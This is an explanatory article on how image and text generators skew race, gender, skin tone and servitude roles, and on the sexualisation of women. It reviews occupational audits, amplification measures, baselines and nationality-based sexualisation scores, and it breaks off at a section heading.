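# Representation of race, gender and servitude in outputs of generative AI models

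## How generators work and how bias enters their outputs

An image generator is an AI model that makes a new picture from a typed request, or prompt. Two studies used prompts that named an occupation but not a gender or race. Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, gave Stable Diffusion the prompt "A photo of the face of a housekeeper" and collected 100 pictures. Their automatic classifier labelled all 100 as women, and the faces tended towards darker skin. Naik and Nushi (2023), in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, asked OpenAI's DALL-E 2 for portraits of a chief executive officer, and almost none showed a woman.

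Other generators, which write stories or make video, also tend to show some groups leading, others serving, and others as objects of desire. Researchers study who appears in these outputs, in what role, and how far the pattern departs from some standard. The patterns vary widely between systems. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) compared five more recent image generators and found that none of the chief executives from Grok-2 and Stable Diffusion XL Turbo were women, while 70 per cent of those from DALL-E 3 were. These figures are rough because they are based on about ten pictures per generator.

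### How generators learn

Developers train a text-to-image diffusion model on a very large collection of captioned pictures from the web. They add random noise to a picture until nothing recognisable remains, and train a neural network to estimate the noise from the noisy picture and its caption so that a program can remove it. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers so that, given the word "nurse", the program removes noise in a way that leaves the shapes and colours common in pictures with that word in the caption. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, using the user's prompt in place of a caption. Different starting noise produces a different face.

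A prompt such as "a housekeeper" does not specify age, sex, skin colour, clothing or the room. Bianchi and colleagues point out that an image has to show these details. The model therefore fills in each one according to what its training made probable.

A language model learns from text that a training program has split into words and pieces of words. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and the program then adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the piece that actually came next. After training, the model writes by producing one piece, adding it to the text and repeating the step.

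Suppose 90 of every 100 sentences in the training text that begin "The housekeeper dried" continue with "her" and ten with "his". A well-trained model will give "her" a probability of about 90 per cent. If the program picks words in proportion to their probability, about one housekeeper in ten will be a man, but if it always picks the most probable word, every housekeeper will be a woman.

### Where a skew can enter

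Bias first enters through the training data. According to Bianchi and colleagues, the web collections used to train image generators are mostly in English and contain stereotyped and pornographic material. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) also traces the loss of variety first to gaps in the data, and then to models' failure to reproduce all the variety that the data do contain. Outputs alone rarely show which of these two losses is responsible. For example, Bianchi and colleagues' method classed 99 per cent of the software developers in Stable Diffusion's images as white, compared with 56 per cent of actual American software developers, and either loss could produce such a gap.

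Captions also add bias, because people tend to mention what they find unusual. If captions call a man "a doctor" and a woman "a female doctor", a model trained on them comes to associate "doctor" on its own with pictures of men. Linguists call the unnamed usual case "unmarked". Robert Wolfe and Aylin Caliskan found this pattern in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text and that Stable Diffusion uses to interpret prompts. CLIP tends to associate "person" with white and male faces and to name the race or gender of others. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, which reviews that work, Balestri (2026) ran four prompts such as "a person" and "someone" 400 times each on two commercial generators. More than 96 per cent of the 3,200 pictures showed white people. Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image produced mostly women, while OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 produced mostly men. A male default in captions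 cannot explain Google's result, so different data or a later step must have outweighed it.

One such later step is guidance, a setting that controls how strongly the prompt steers a diffusion model. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, describe its target as follows:

probability of a picture ∝ p(picture) × p(prompt | picture)^w

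where w is the guidance scale. Take an idealised case in which pictures of men and women are equally common overall, but the model rates a picture of a man as twice as good a match for "chief executive". At w = 1 the odds are two to one, or 67 per cent men. At w = 3 they are eight to one, or 89 per cent. The training data have not changed at all.

Kim and colleagues measured the effect on two generators, FLUX.2 and Stable Diffusion 3. On FLUX.2, changing the guidance scale moved the share of women in pictures of a given occupation by 15.9 percentage points on average. Higher guidance strengthened the real-world majority in 96.2 per cent of test cases for jobs that men dominate, but in only 39.6 per cent for jobs that women dominate. On Stable Diffusion 3 the difference was small (75.0 against 70.8 per cent). The researchers attribute the asymmetry to the empty prompt that guidance uses. In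 practice, guidance compares the result for the prompt with the result for an empty prompt and exaggerates the difference. The models' empty-prompt pictures lean towards women, so the exaggeration pushes towards men. When the researchers shifted the empty prompt towards "male", the asymmetry shrank on both generators, which is good evidence that they had found at least part of the cause.

Generated text also tends towards the typical. For *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had four language models write more than 1.5 million profiles of American workers. For the median occupation, two of the models, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium, gave every profile the same gender. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) cites evidence that variety falls with each stage of training after the first. This is a tendency rather than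 a rule, since *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models are too varied for their target. It also found that fine-tuning, meaning further training on a smaller chosen set of material, can correct both too little and too much variety.

Many developers also train on human ratings. Raters pick the better of two outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the generator until its outputs score well with that model. The ratings reflect the raters' tastes. For text, *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) describes a "typicality bias", a preference for familiar wording. For images, *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) examined two public sets of ratings in which raters chose between a picture of a man and a picture of a woman doing the same thing. In one set, raters favoured the man for 18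 of 26 activities; in the other, they favoured the woman for 11 of 18.

The researchers then compared two video generators with versions tuned on such ratings, using prompts that named an ethnicity but no gender. The share of men among the people generated rose from about 88 to about 92 per cent for one generator, and from about 74 to about 76 per cent for the other. Tuning on the ratings therefore increased the skew somewhat, but most of it was already present.

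Ratings can do more damage where raters disagree. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that tuned language models produce the majority's favourite answer far more often than the majority's size would warrant. The cause is a penalty that keeps the tuned model close to the original. The standard formula raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β, where β is the weight of the penalty. If two answers were equally likely before tuning, raters split 60 to 40, and β = 0.1, the odds of 1.5 become about 58 to one, so the answer that 60 per cent of raters preferred appears 98 per cent of the time.

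Finally, developers add instructions that the user never sees. In many recent image systems, a language model first interprets and expands the prompt. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) found stronger demographic skews in four such systems than in four without a language model. The eight systems also differ in other ways, so this comparison alone is weak evidence that the language model causes the skew. A more telling test removed the developer's standing instructions, and gendered words then became much rarer in the system's internal version of neutral prompts. Developers can also add variety at this stage through prompt rewriting, in which the system changes the user's prompt before it reaches the generator, as Google did with Gemini.

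### Kinds of harm

Representational harm comes from how a group is portrayed. Allocative harm is the loss of something people need or want, such as a job or a welfare benefit. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) illustrates the difference with hiring. A system that associates leadership with men spreads a stereotype about who can lead, and if it also shapes an employer's decisions, women lose out on jobs.

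Some definitions of representational harm are broader than others. *Back to the Communities* (2025) includes stereotypes, demeaning depictions and the complete absence of a group. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) requires that a system reinforce the subordination of a social group. Whether some disputed cases count as harm depends on which definition is used. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) distinguish a system's behaviour from its effects in the world. Counting pictures measures the behaviour, but finding out whether anyone is worse off because of it requires evidence about people.

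Omission and stereotyping are two of the four forms of portrayal that come up most often. Omission means that a group appears less often than a stated baseline would suggest. In the worker profiles of van der Linden and colleagues, Black workers fell about nine percentage points below their share in labour statistics and nearly vanished from many occupations. Stereotyping attaches one trait or role to a whole group. When Bianchi and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for an American man with his car, the car was shiny and new, but the car it produced for an Ethiopian man was in bad condition.

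Subordination means that members of a group appear in dependent or serving roles more often than in dominant ones. Bianchi and colleagues found that most generated cooks were non-white and most generated chefs, who are better paid, were white, although in American statistics the white share is higher among cooks than among chefs. Sexualisation means that a person appears as a sexual object when the prompt did not ask for it. According to *GLEaN* (Ding, Bent and Wendell, 2026), Sourojit Ghosh and Aylin Caliskan found this disproportionately in Stable Diffusion's pictures of Latin American, Mexican, Indian and Egyptian women. One picture can fit several of these categories.

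### Servitude and its older images

Servitude means work or status under another person's command. It ranges from paid domestic service through indentured labour, in which a contract binds the worker for years, to slavery, in which the law treats a person as property. A housekeeper who can resign is in a very different position from an enslaved woman. It still makes sense to study these forms together because European and American fiction, painting and advertising often portrayed servants and slaves using the same conventions, and much of that material is now online.

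The loyal servant and the mammy are two of four recurring stock figures. The loyal servant puts the master's interests before his own and wants nothing else. In Daniel Defoe's *Robinson Crusoe* (1719), Friday places Crusoe's foot on his own head to show that he will serve him. The mammy is a large, cheerful Black woman in apron and headscarf, devoted to the white family whose children she raises. American audiences knew her from the film *Gone with the Wind* and from the Aunt Jemima pancake brand, whose owner kept the name until 2021.

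The stereotype of the exotic or available woman presents women from colonised or enslaved peoples as always sexually willing. European painters placed such women in harems, and American slaveholders used the same idea to excuse rape. Bianchi and colleagues note that dominant groups long used "exotic" to label peoples they thought uncivilised. The word still affects outputs, as their prompt for an exotic person produced figures with darker skin and non-European ornament. The stereotype of the contented slave shows him singing and dancing, with no wish to be free. Defenders of slavery relied on this image, and minstrel shows put it on stage. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, replied in his 1845 autobiography that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy.

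A single feature is not enough to make a picture an instance of one of these figures. A Black woman in an apron may simply be a cook, but the resemblance to the mammy becomes hard to dismiss when she also wears a headscarf, smiles and is shown with a white child, and the prompt included none of these details.

### Audits and baselines

An audit is a systematic test in which researchers fix a list of prompts, collect many outputs for each, code the people in them and compare the counts with a baseline, the distribution they take as their standard. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran 150 prompts 100 times each on three generators and had another AI model assign every face to a racial group. To check the coding, they measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Two human coders reached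 0.786 with each other and 0.715 on average with the model. Agreement was only 0.463 for faces that someone had coded as Hispanic, so counts for that group deserve little weight.

The choice of baseline affects measured bias as much as the coding does. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) uses American labour statistics for 2023, in which women held 31 per cent of chief executive posts. A set of 100 generated portraits of chief executives that included 31 women would match that baseline exactly but fall 19 women short of equal shares, a gap about twice the margin of error for a sample of this size. Mucher and colleagues express such gaps as a total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions and runs from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. The portraits would score 0 against the labour statistics and 0.19 against equal shares.

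Each baseline measures something different. Labour statistics show whether outputs match the present workforce, though van der Linden and colleagues stress that these statistics are a description of the workforce, not an ideal. About five per cent of American lawyers are Black, so a generator that matched the workforce would still show about 95 lawyers in every 100 who are not Black. Equal shares show which group a generator favours when the prompt does not specify one, and Cai and colleagues use them only as a diagnostic for this. The training data show whether the model has added to the skew it learned. When a skew is larger in the outputs than in the baseline, researchers call this amplification.

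Measured bias also depends on which population the outputs are compared with. Of the three generators that Mucher and colleagues tested, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo matched the US census worst, but its many Asian faces brought it closer to the world population.

Even within one country's labour statistics, researchers must choose which figures to compare with the images. For the prompt "cleaner", Gupta and Brown could have used janitors, of whom about 29 per cent are women, or maids and housekeepers, of whom about 89 per cent are. They used a weighted average of 46 per cent. Here the choice affected the size of the gap between the images and the statistics but not its direction, because women appeared in only 8 to 20 per cent of the pictures from the four versions of Stable Diffusion they audited, below all three figures.

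## Portraits of workers, from chief executives to cleaners

Most research on social bias in image generators concerns pictures of people at work, as Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) note in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. Governments publish figures on who holds which job, so audits of occupations have a baseline. The audits still sometimes contradict each other, often because researchers worded their prompts or labelled faces differently.

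### The steps of an audit

Gupta and Brown chose 20 occupations for their audit of Stable Diffusion, ten traditionally held by men, such as engineer and surgeon, and ten traditionally held by women, such as nurse and florist. They included scientist and cleaner because American women hold close to half of those jobs, which makes a skew towards either sex easy to see.

They then wrote five gender-neutral prompts for each job, such as "a headshot of a scientist" and "a person working as a scientist". An audit needs several wordings because a small change can reverse the result. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) found that Stable Diffusion produced mostly men for "A portrait photo of an attorney" and mostly women for "A photo of an attorney at work". While preparing *Beyond the Prompt*, Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025)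 found that the very short prompt "a surgeon" often produced a group of people, so they used "a portrait of a surgeon" instead.

Gupta and Brown generated 20 pictures for each prompt with each of four versions of Stable Diffusion. They used the same 20 random seeds every time; these are the numbers that determine the starting noise. This produced 8,000 pictures, or 100 for each job from each version. With 100 pictures, a share near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

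Researchers then label the person in every picture. Gupta and Brown used DeepFace, a free program that labels a face "Man" or "Woman". Vandewiele and colleagues labelled all 15,000 of their pictures by eye. Girrbach and colleagues, who had more than two million pictures, used one program to find each person and cut them out of the scene, and an AI model to label the cut-out figure's gender. Removing the background prevents the model from labelling a figure "woman" because, for example, the scene is a kitchen. The model correctly labelled 228 of 229 photographs that people had already labelled. All of these methods classify figures by appearance alone and use only two genders.

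Women make up 48 per cent of scientists in American labour statistics, but only 1 to 18 per cent of those in the pictures, depending on the version of Stable Diffusion. The gap of 30 to 47 percentage points is three to five times the margin of error. However, the official category ranges from physicists, of whom about 20 per cent are women, to psychologists, of whom about 75 per cent are. If the prompt "scientist" mainly produces pictures of physicists, the version that showed 18 per cent women is only two points below the real share.

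A shortage of women is not always amplification, since the skew in the pictures may still be smaller than the baseline's. Seshadri and colleagues compute amplification as

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T is the percentage in the baseline. For the worst version's scientists, with the labour statistics as baseline, A = 49 − 2 = 47 points, so the skew is much larger in the pictures. Nurses are different. In the American workforce 87 per cent of them are women, and DeepFace labelled 60 per cent of the nurses from the version called SDXL as women. The pictures are 27 points short of women, but A = 10 − 37 = −27, so their skew is smaller than the workforce's. Gupta and Brown use the term "amplification gap" for the shortage in both cases, which makes their figures easy to misread.

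The formula also misleads when the majority gender in a job is reversed in the images. Women are 92 per cent of American hair stylists but were 31 per cent of SDXL's. The formula gives 19 − 42 = −23, which looks like a milder version of the usual stereotype, even though the pictures show a male majority. Seshadri and colleagues leave such jobs out of their averages.

### The first audits

Several audits of this kind came out in 2023. Bianchi and colleagues published their study, first posted in 2022, comparing the workers Stable Diffusion depicted with American labour statistics. *Stable Bias*, by Sasha Luccioni and colleagues, covered about 150 occupations and found mostly white and mostly male faces, without assigning a gender or race to individual pictures. Journalists at Bloomberg used Stable Diffusion to generate thousands of portraits of people in well-paid and badly paid jobs, and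 found that lighter skin dominated the well-paid jobs.

At Microsoft, Naik and Nushi compared labour statistics, image search results and generated pictures for the same jobs. Earlier research they cite found a small skew in search results, where a job with 50 per cent women in the statistics would have about 45 per cent. The skew in generated pictures was much larger. Of 43 occupations, only eight in DALL-E 2's pictures and seven in Stable Diffusion's came within five percentage points of the real share of women. Yet the correlation between the generated and real shares was 0.84 for DALL-E 2 and 0.87 for Stable Diffusion, out of a maximum of 1. The generators reflected fairly well which jobs have more women than others, but got most of the actual shares wrong.

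Naik and Nushi paid three people to label each picture and used the majority label. By this count, DALL-E 2 produced no Black workers in 72 per cent of occupations, and Stable Diffusion produced none in 37 per cent. Chance cannot explain so many zeros, even with only 50 pictures per job. If ten per cent of workers in a job are Black, a random sample of 50 will include no Black workers only about once in 200 tries.

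### Gender in newer generators

Gupta and Brown tested four versions of Stable Diffusion, released between 2022 and 2024. Averaged over the 20 jobs, about half of American workers are men. Men made up 77.0 per cent of the pictures from version 1.5, 77.3 per cent from version 2.1, 81.0 per cent from SDXL and 70.1 per cent from version 3 Medium. The newest version was the closest to the workforce, but the improvement was uneven across jobs. Men made up 45 per cent of its teachers, compared with between 76 and 83 per cent in the three older versions. They made up 98 per cent of its pilots, compared with between 80 and 88 per cent in the older versions and 91 per cent among real pilots.

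Girrbach and colleagues compared pictures from five generators in the Stable Diffusion and FLUX families with labour statistics for 365 occupations. In male-dominated jobs, the pictures had a higher share of men than the workforce in 79 to 88 per cent of cases, depending on the generator. In female-dominated jobs, they had a higher share of women in only 41 to 63 per cent of cases. This asymmetry would arise if the generators both exaggerated whichever sex is in the majority and added men in every job. The two effects would add up in men's jobs and partly cancel out in women's jobs.

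*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025), a benchmark of commercial systems, fits this account. Contreras gave 13 generators the same 75 prompts, 25 for each of three kinds of job. Men appeared in 93.0 per cent of the pictures of stereotypically male jobs, against 81.1 per cent in American labour statistics. For jobs with no strong stereotype, the figures were 68.3 and 49.8 per cent. For stereotypically female jobs they were 22.5 and 17.0 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Contreras describes this last result as a shortage of men in the pictures, but the study's averages show a higher share of men in the pictures than in the labour statistics.

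The 13 systems differed a great deal. Contreras ranked them by dividing the distance from 50 per cent men in the pictures by the same distance in the workforce. For the male jobs, Amazon's Nova Canvas produced 64 per cent men, which is 14 points from an even split, compared with 31 in the workforce, so its skew was 55 per cent smaller. For the female jobs it produced 37.5 per cent men, a skew 62 per cent smaller than the workforce's. Its average reduction of about 59 per cent was by far the best result.

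Runway's Gen-4 came last, although an audit that reported only the overall share of men would have ranked it among the fairest. Men made up 46.7 per cent of its pictures overall, but 96 per cent of those for the male jobs and 4 per cent of those for the female ones.

These rankings are rough. Nova Canvas's 64 per cent has a margin of error of about 19 points because there were only 25 pictures for each kind of job. The labour figures came from searches by four language models. Contreras works for Aymara, the company whose software scored the pictures, though the software agreed with a human rater on 135 of 140 pictures. The gap between Nova Canvas and the rest is probably real, but nobody outside Amazon knows the cause. Contreras thinks the most likely explanation is hidden changes to the user's prompt.

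Vandewiele and colleagues avoided hidden changes in their hospital audit by running six open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on their own computers. They asked for portraits of people in five jobs, using either no adjective or "aesthetic", "beautiful", "corporate" or "neutral". Each model produced 100 pictures for each combination of job and wording. The table gives the percentage of men, averaged over the five wordings.

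| Generator | Surgeon | Cardiologist | Hospital director | Paramedic | Nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HunyuanImage 2.1 | 100 | 93 | 85 | 100 | 0 |
| HiDream-I1-dev | 100 | 96 | 43 | 93 | 0 |
| Qwen-Image | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 0 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 23 | 73 | 17 | 9 | 0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 92 | 92 | 85 | 67 | 0 |
| SDXL | 97 | 93 | 82 | 63 | 0 |

All six models favoured the same gender for only two of the five jobs. They showed every nurse as a woman and most cardiologists as men. Vandewiele and colleagues say in their summary that all six also showed surgeons as mostly men, but their figures for FLUX.1-dev contradict this. About 22 per cent of American surgeons are women. The share of women among FLUX.1-dev's surgeons was 55 points higher than that, while the other five models' shares were 14 to 22 points lower.

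Adjectives in the prompt had a large effect in some models and almost none in others. In FLUX.1-dev, 67 per cent of surgeons were men with "corporate" but only 5 per cent with "beautiful", so a single figure for the model's bias would mean little without the prompt. Qwen-Image's surgeons were men whatever the adjective.

### Skin tone and income

Counting racial groups misses colorism, the unequal treatment of people by skin tone, which also happens within a racial group. Maurya, Shukla and Panat (2026) tested image generators for it in *Colorism in Multimodal AI*. They measured skin tone on the Monk scale, which has ten steps from lightest to darkest and comes with sample colours for comparison. Many earlier studies used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists developed to sort skin into six types by how it burns or tans in the sun. It distinguishes light tones better than dark ones.

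To decide who should apply the Monk skin tone scale, the researchers tested three AI models and 60 people on photographs whose correct value was known. The best model, GPT-5 mini, placed 81 per cent of faces in the correct one of three broad skin tone bands, while people averaged 59 per cent. The model's typical error was 0.9 steps on the scale, compared with 1.5 for people. People are evidently poor at this task, so human coding is not automatically the better standard.

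The researchers then asked three commercial generators for an identity-card portrait of someone in each of 210 occupations, once "from a high income family" and once "from a low income family". Among the 2,515 usable portraits, 96.4 per cent of the high-income ones and 69.4 per cent of the low-income ones fell in the lighter half of the scale. The average difference between high-income and low-income portraits was about 1.6 steps for OpenAI's GPT-5 Image-mini, 1.5 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and 0.8 for xAI's Grok-2.

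This design compares two wordings, so it needs no labour statistics. Each job appears equally often with both wordings, so the mix of jobs cannot explain the difference. However, the coding model was given the whole portrait and may have coded a face as darker because of shabby clothes or surroundings. A second version of the prompts, which asked for a plain background, no make-up and a neutral expression, makes this less likely to be the main cause. With those prompts, 96.8 per cent of the high-income portraits and 75.9 per cent of the low-income ones were coded as light-skinned. The experiment shows that the generators link wealth with light skin, but not which skin tones appear when a user leaves income out.

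### Why cleaners are men and housekeepers are women

In Gupta and Brown's audit, 80 to 92 per cent of the cleaners pictured were men, but all 100 housekeepers in Bianchi and colleagues' study were women. The two jobs involve much the same work. The difference could come from the generators, the way the researchers labelled faces, or the choice of word in the prompt.

The choice of generator explains little of the difference between the studies. Bianchi and colleagues used an early version of Stable Diffusion, as did Naik and Nushi, who also found that nearly all housekeepers were women. The oldest version that Gupta and Brown tested, Stable Diffusion 1.5, is closely related to those versions, yet 86 per cent of the cleaners it generated were men.

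The face classifier deserves more suspicion. DeepFace labelled 40 per cent of SDXL's nurses as men, but Vandewiele and colleagues looked at 500 nurses from the same generator and saw no men. DeepFace also labelled 42 per cent of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's nurses as men. Across the five generators that Girrbach and colleagues tested, including Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, women made up an average of about 96 per cent of the people in nursing jobs, so no single generator can have produced more than about 20 per cent men.

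DeepFace was trained mainly on real photographs, and Gupta and Brown ran it with a setting that returns a label even when it finds no face. The classifier may not be the only cause of the disagreement, though, because they also used different prompts and generated smaller images, 512 pixels wide instead of 1,024.

If DeepFace labelled 40 per cent of all women as men and never made the opposite mistake, it would count only 60 per cent of the women, so the true share of women would be the measured share divided by 0.6. Among the cleaners, the measured 8 to 20 per cent would become about 13 to 33 per cent, and most of them would still be men.

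However, the same correction would overturn another finding of Gupta and Brown's audit, that men appeared in 57.6 per cent of the pictures of traditionally female jobs. Dividing the remaining 42.4 per cent by 0.6 gives about 71 per cent women.

An error rate of 40 per cent is probably too high. One of the two researchers checked 50 random pictures by eye and agreed with DeepFace on 48, whereas that rate should have produced about eight disagreements. But this was a small check by one person, and the results for nurses remain unexplained. The claim that these generators show mostly men in jobs held mostly by women is therefore much less secure than the finding about scientists, of whom no more than 30 per cent would be women even after the same correction.

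The best explanation is the word used in the prompt. Naik and Nushi tested both "housekeeper" and "custodian", an American term for the caretaker of a building, on the same generator and with human coders. Nearly every housekeeper in the images was a woman, but the share of women among the custodians was lower than in the labour statistics. In the American workforce, most janitors are men and most maids and housekeepers are women. "Cleaner" can refer to either group, but the generators seem to depict cleaners as janitors, perhaps partly because of prompts that mention "a workplace setting".

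Prompts that describe the task without naming the job give a different result. When Girrbach and colleagues asked for pictures of people doing household chores, women made up 62 per cent of those cleaning a bathroom and 68 per cent of those doing laundry. Generators show women more often for these tasks, men more often for the job title "cleaner", and almost only women for "housekeeper". An audit that used only "cleaner" would miss the stereotype of the female domestic servant. Researchers could compare the job titles directly by giving "cleaner", "janitor" and "housekeeper" to one generator and having people label every picture.

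### How much amplification comes from the captions

Differences in wording also affect comparisons with the training data. Seshadri and colleagues could compare Stable Diffusion's output with its training data because the training pictures and captions are public. For each of 62 occupations, they generated 500 pictures with each of four prompts and compared the share of women with the share in 500 training pictures whose captions mentioned the job. The skew was on average 12.57 percentage points larger in the generated pictures, which is puzzling because training is supposed to make a model match its data.

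They attribute this to differences between the captions and the prompts. Nearly 60 per cent of the captions specified a gender, while none of the prompts did. Captions also mention gender more often when it is unusual for the job. In the training data, 68 per cent of the captions for female mechanics specified the gender, against 30 per cent for male mechanics. Pictures of women therefore tend to have captions such as "female mechanic", which differ from a prompt that simply asks for a mechanic.

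The researchers illustrate the effect with engineers. Women were 25 per cent of the engineers in the training pictures and 10 per cent in the generated ones, an amplification of 15 points. But women were also 10 per cent of the engineers in training pictures whose captions didn't mention gender, so the amplification is zero when the generated pictures are compared with those.

The same word can also have different meanings in captions and prompts. Some training captions with the word "president" referred to heads of business associations or the president of a charity, while the prompt produced images of national leaders. To allow for this, Seshadri and colleagues picked the captions most similar in wording to their prompts.

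| Training pictures used for comparison | Average amplification, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Any caption that mentions the job | 12.57 |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Only captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |

Finally, they removed the difference in wording completely by using the training captions as prompts. Amplification fell to 0.68 points, and to 2.05 points for captions without gender words.

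About two thirds of the apparent amplification thus came from comparing dissimilar texts. The remaining 4.35 points are an average, and the figure varied widely by prompt. It was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of", too small to distinguish from zero, and 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of", too large to attribute to chance. Seshadri and colleagues suspect that further differences between captions and prompts contribute to the remainder. CLIP, which interprets the prompts, may also add bias, but they could not check this because its training data are not public.

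The objection applies only to comparisons with the training data, not to the gap between generated pictures and labour statistics. A generator that reproduced its training pictures perfectly would still show too few female engineers if the pictures with plain captions showed too few. The objection does change the likely remedy, because if the model mostly reproduces a skew already in the data, developers have more to gain from changing the pictures and rewriting the captions than from looking for a fault in the training method. The evidence comes from two early versions of Stable Diffusion, and outsiders cannot repeat the test on commercial generators whose training data are secret.

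### Prompts that ask for diversity

Users can try to correct the skew by changing the prompt. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* tested this on five generators by adding a request to "ensure diversity across gender and ethnicity across the batch" and to avoid stereotypes. Each generator made ten pictures for each of five jobs, with and without the request.

The request often replaced one uniform result with another. Grok-2's chief executives and software engineers went from no women to all women. Stable Diffusion XL Turbo's nurses went from all white to all Black, and all were still women. The share of women among Google's Imagen 4 software engineers rose from zero to 90 per cent. DALL-E 3's chief executives became more racially varied, going from eight Asian people in ten to four Asian, four white and two Black, but all ten were now women. The share of women among FLUX.1-dev's chief executives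 fell from 56 to 33 per cent, though with ten pictures a change of that size could be chance.

The design of the test probably explains part of the overshooting. The prompt asks for variety across a batch, but the sample code published with the study requests one picture at a time, and the generator has no record of the others. A single picture can look diverse only by showing someone who breaks the stereotype, so ten pictures that each do this will all break it in the same direction.

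More detailed instructions can also narrow a gap for the wrong reason. When Maurya and colleagues asked for a plain background and a neutral expression, the gap between high- and low-income portraits in the share showing light-skinned people fell from 33 to 21 percentage points. The low-income portraits became lighter while the high-income ones hardly changed, so dark-skinned people became rarer overall.

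Stating a gender in the prompt usually produces pictures of that gender. In tests by Naik and Nushi, about 5 per cent of DALL-E 2's pictures for prompts such as "male childcare worker" showed the wrong gender. Stable Diffusion did worse, especially when the request went against the stereotype. It showed men in 24 per cent of its pictures for "female police officer" and women in 60 per cent of those for "male administrative assistant". Pictures of the less usual gender for a job also tended to look less like real photographs.

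A user who wants pictures of ten varied chief executives is therefore better off choosing the mix beforehand and writing a separate prompt for each person than asking ten times for "diversity". But the user has to notice the skew first, and someone who needs only one picture has nothing to compare it with.

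## Sexualised images of women

Image generators sometimes sexualise women whom the prompt describes only by sex or nationality. Many people first heard of this through Lensa, a photo-retouching app from Prisma Labs. The app became very popular in late 2022 because of Magic Avatars, a feature that used Stable Diffusion to turn users' selfies into stylised portraits.

Melissa Heikkilä, a reporter of Asian heritage, described the avatars that the Lensa app made of her in MIT Technology Review (2022). Of the 100 avatars, 16 were topless and another 14 showed her in very little clothing and in sexualised poses. Her colleagues' avatars showed them as astronauts and warriors. When she told the app that she was a man, her avatars wore clothes and looked more like her. Popular Science's *The good and the bad of Lensa’s AI portraits* quotes a similar account by Mia Mercado, who is half white and half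 Filipina. Most of her avatars showed "an ambiguously Asian woman", often with a large chest. Prisma Labs, which makes Lensa, responded that people of all genders face "sporadic sexualization".

Two users are too few to generalise from, and people with striking results are the most likely to write about them. Heikkilä's switch to the male setting is better evidence because the face was hers both times. She suspects the setting changed the prompt. But Lensa supplied the prompts, so the avatars cannot show how much of the sexual content came from Prisma Labs' wording and how much from Stable Diffusion.

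### Scores by nationality

In *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, Ghosh and Caliskan (2023) avoided this problem by writing plain prompts and running Stable Diffusion 2.1 themselves. They requested "a front-facing photo" of a person, a man, a woman or a person of nonbinary gender. They used each of these four terms alone, with each of six continents and with each of 27 countries, for a total of 136 prompts. They generated 50 pictures per prompt, or 6,800 in all.

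The researchers wanted to know whom Stable Diffusion shows as a "person" by default, and found the sexualised pictures by accident. The model's built-in filter replaces a picture with a black square when it detects nudity, and the squares became frequent when prompts named women from Latin America and a few other places. The researchers then ran their pictures through a nudity classifier, which estimates the probability that a picture belongs to each of five categories, including "sexy" (sexually explicit but not pornographic) and "neutral". The average "sexy" score was 0.04 for men, 0.06 for persons, 0.10 for nonbinary people and 0.26 for women, whose scores varied widely by country.

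| Country in the prompt | Average "sexy" score | Average "neutral" score |
|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| Colombia | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Peru | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Mexico | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| India | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| USA | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| Egypt | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Australia | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| UK | 0.16 | 0.89 |
| Ethiopia | 0.14 | 0.91 |
| Japan | 0.13 | 0.90 |

These scores strongly support a claim about Latin American women, which is narrower than the title's "women of color". Images of women from Ethiopia and Japan scored slightly lower than those of women from the UK. Ghosh and Caliskan name Egyptian women among the most sexualised, but Egypt's score is below that of the USA. They count an image as sexualised when its "sexy" score exceeds its "neutral" score, and on average only images of women from Venezuela, Colombia, Peru and Mexico meet that test.

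The low score for Japan also seems inconsistent with the Lensa accounts. Heikkilä compared her avatars to anime and video game characters, but these prompts asked for photographs, so the style of picture may matter as much as the nationality.

There is also an error in the scoring or the averaging. If the five categories are mutually exclusive, their probabilities add up to 1 for each picture, so their averages must too. For Colombia, two of the five averages already add up to 1.24. A difference as small as 0.28 against 0.32 is therefore not meaningful.

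The gap between about 0.7 and 0.16 is harder to dismiss. The researchers also saw that American and European women appeared mostly in headshots, while the pictures of Latin American women showed and accentuated their breasts and hips. The filter had blacked out 17 of the 150 pictures for Colombia, Venezuela and Peru. These were presumably the most explicit, so including them would have raised the scores further.

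### How far to trust a nudity classifier

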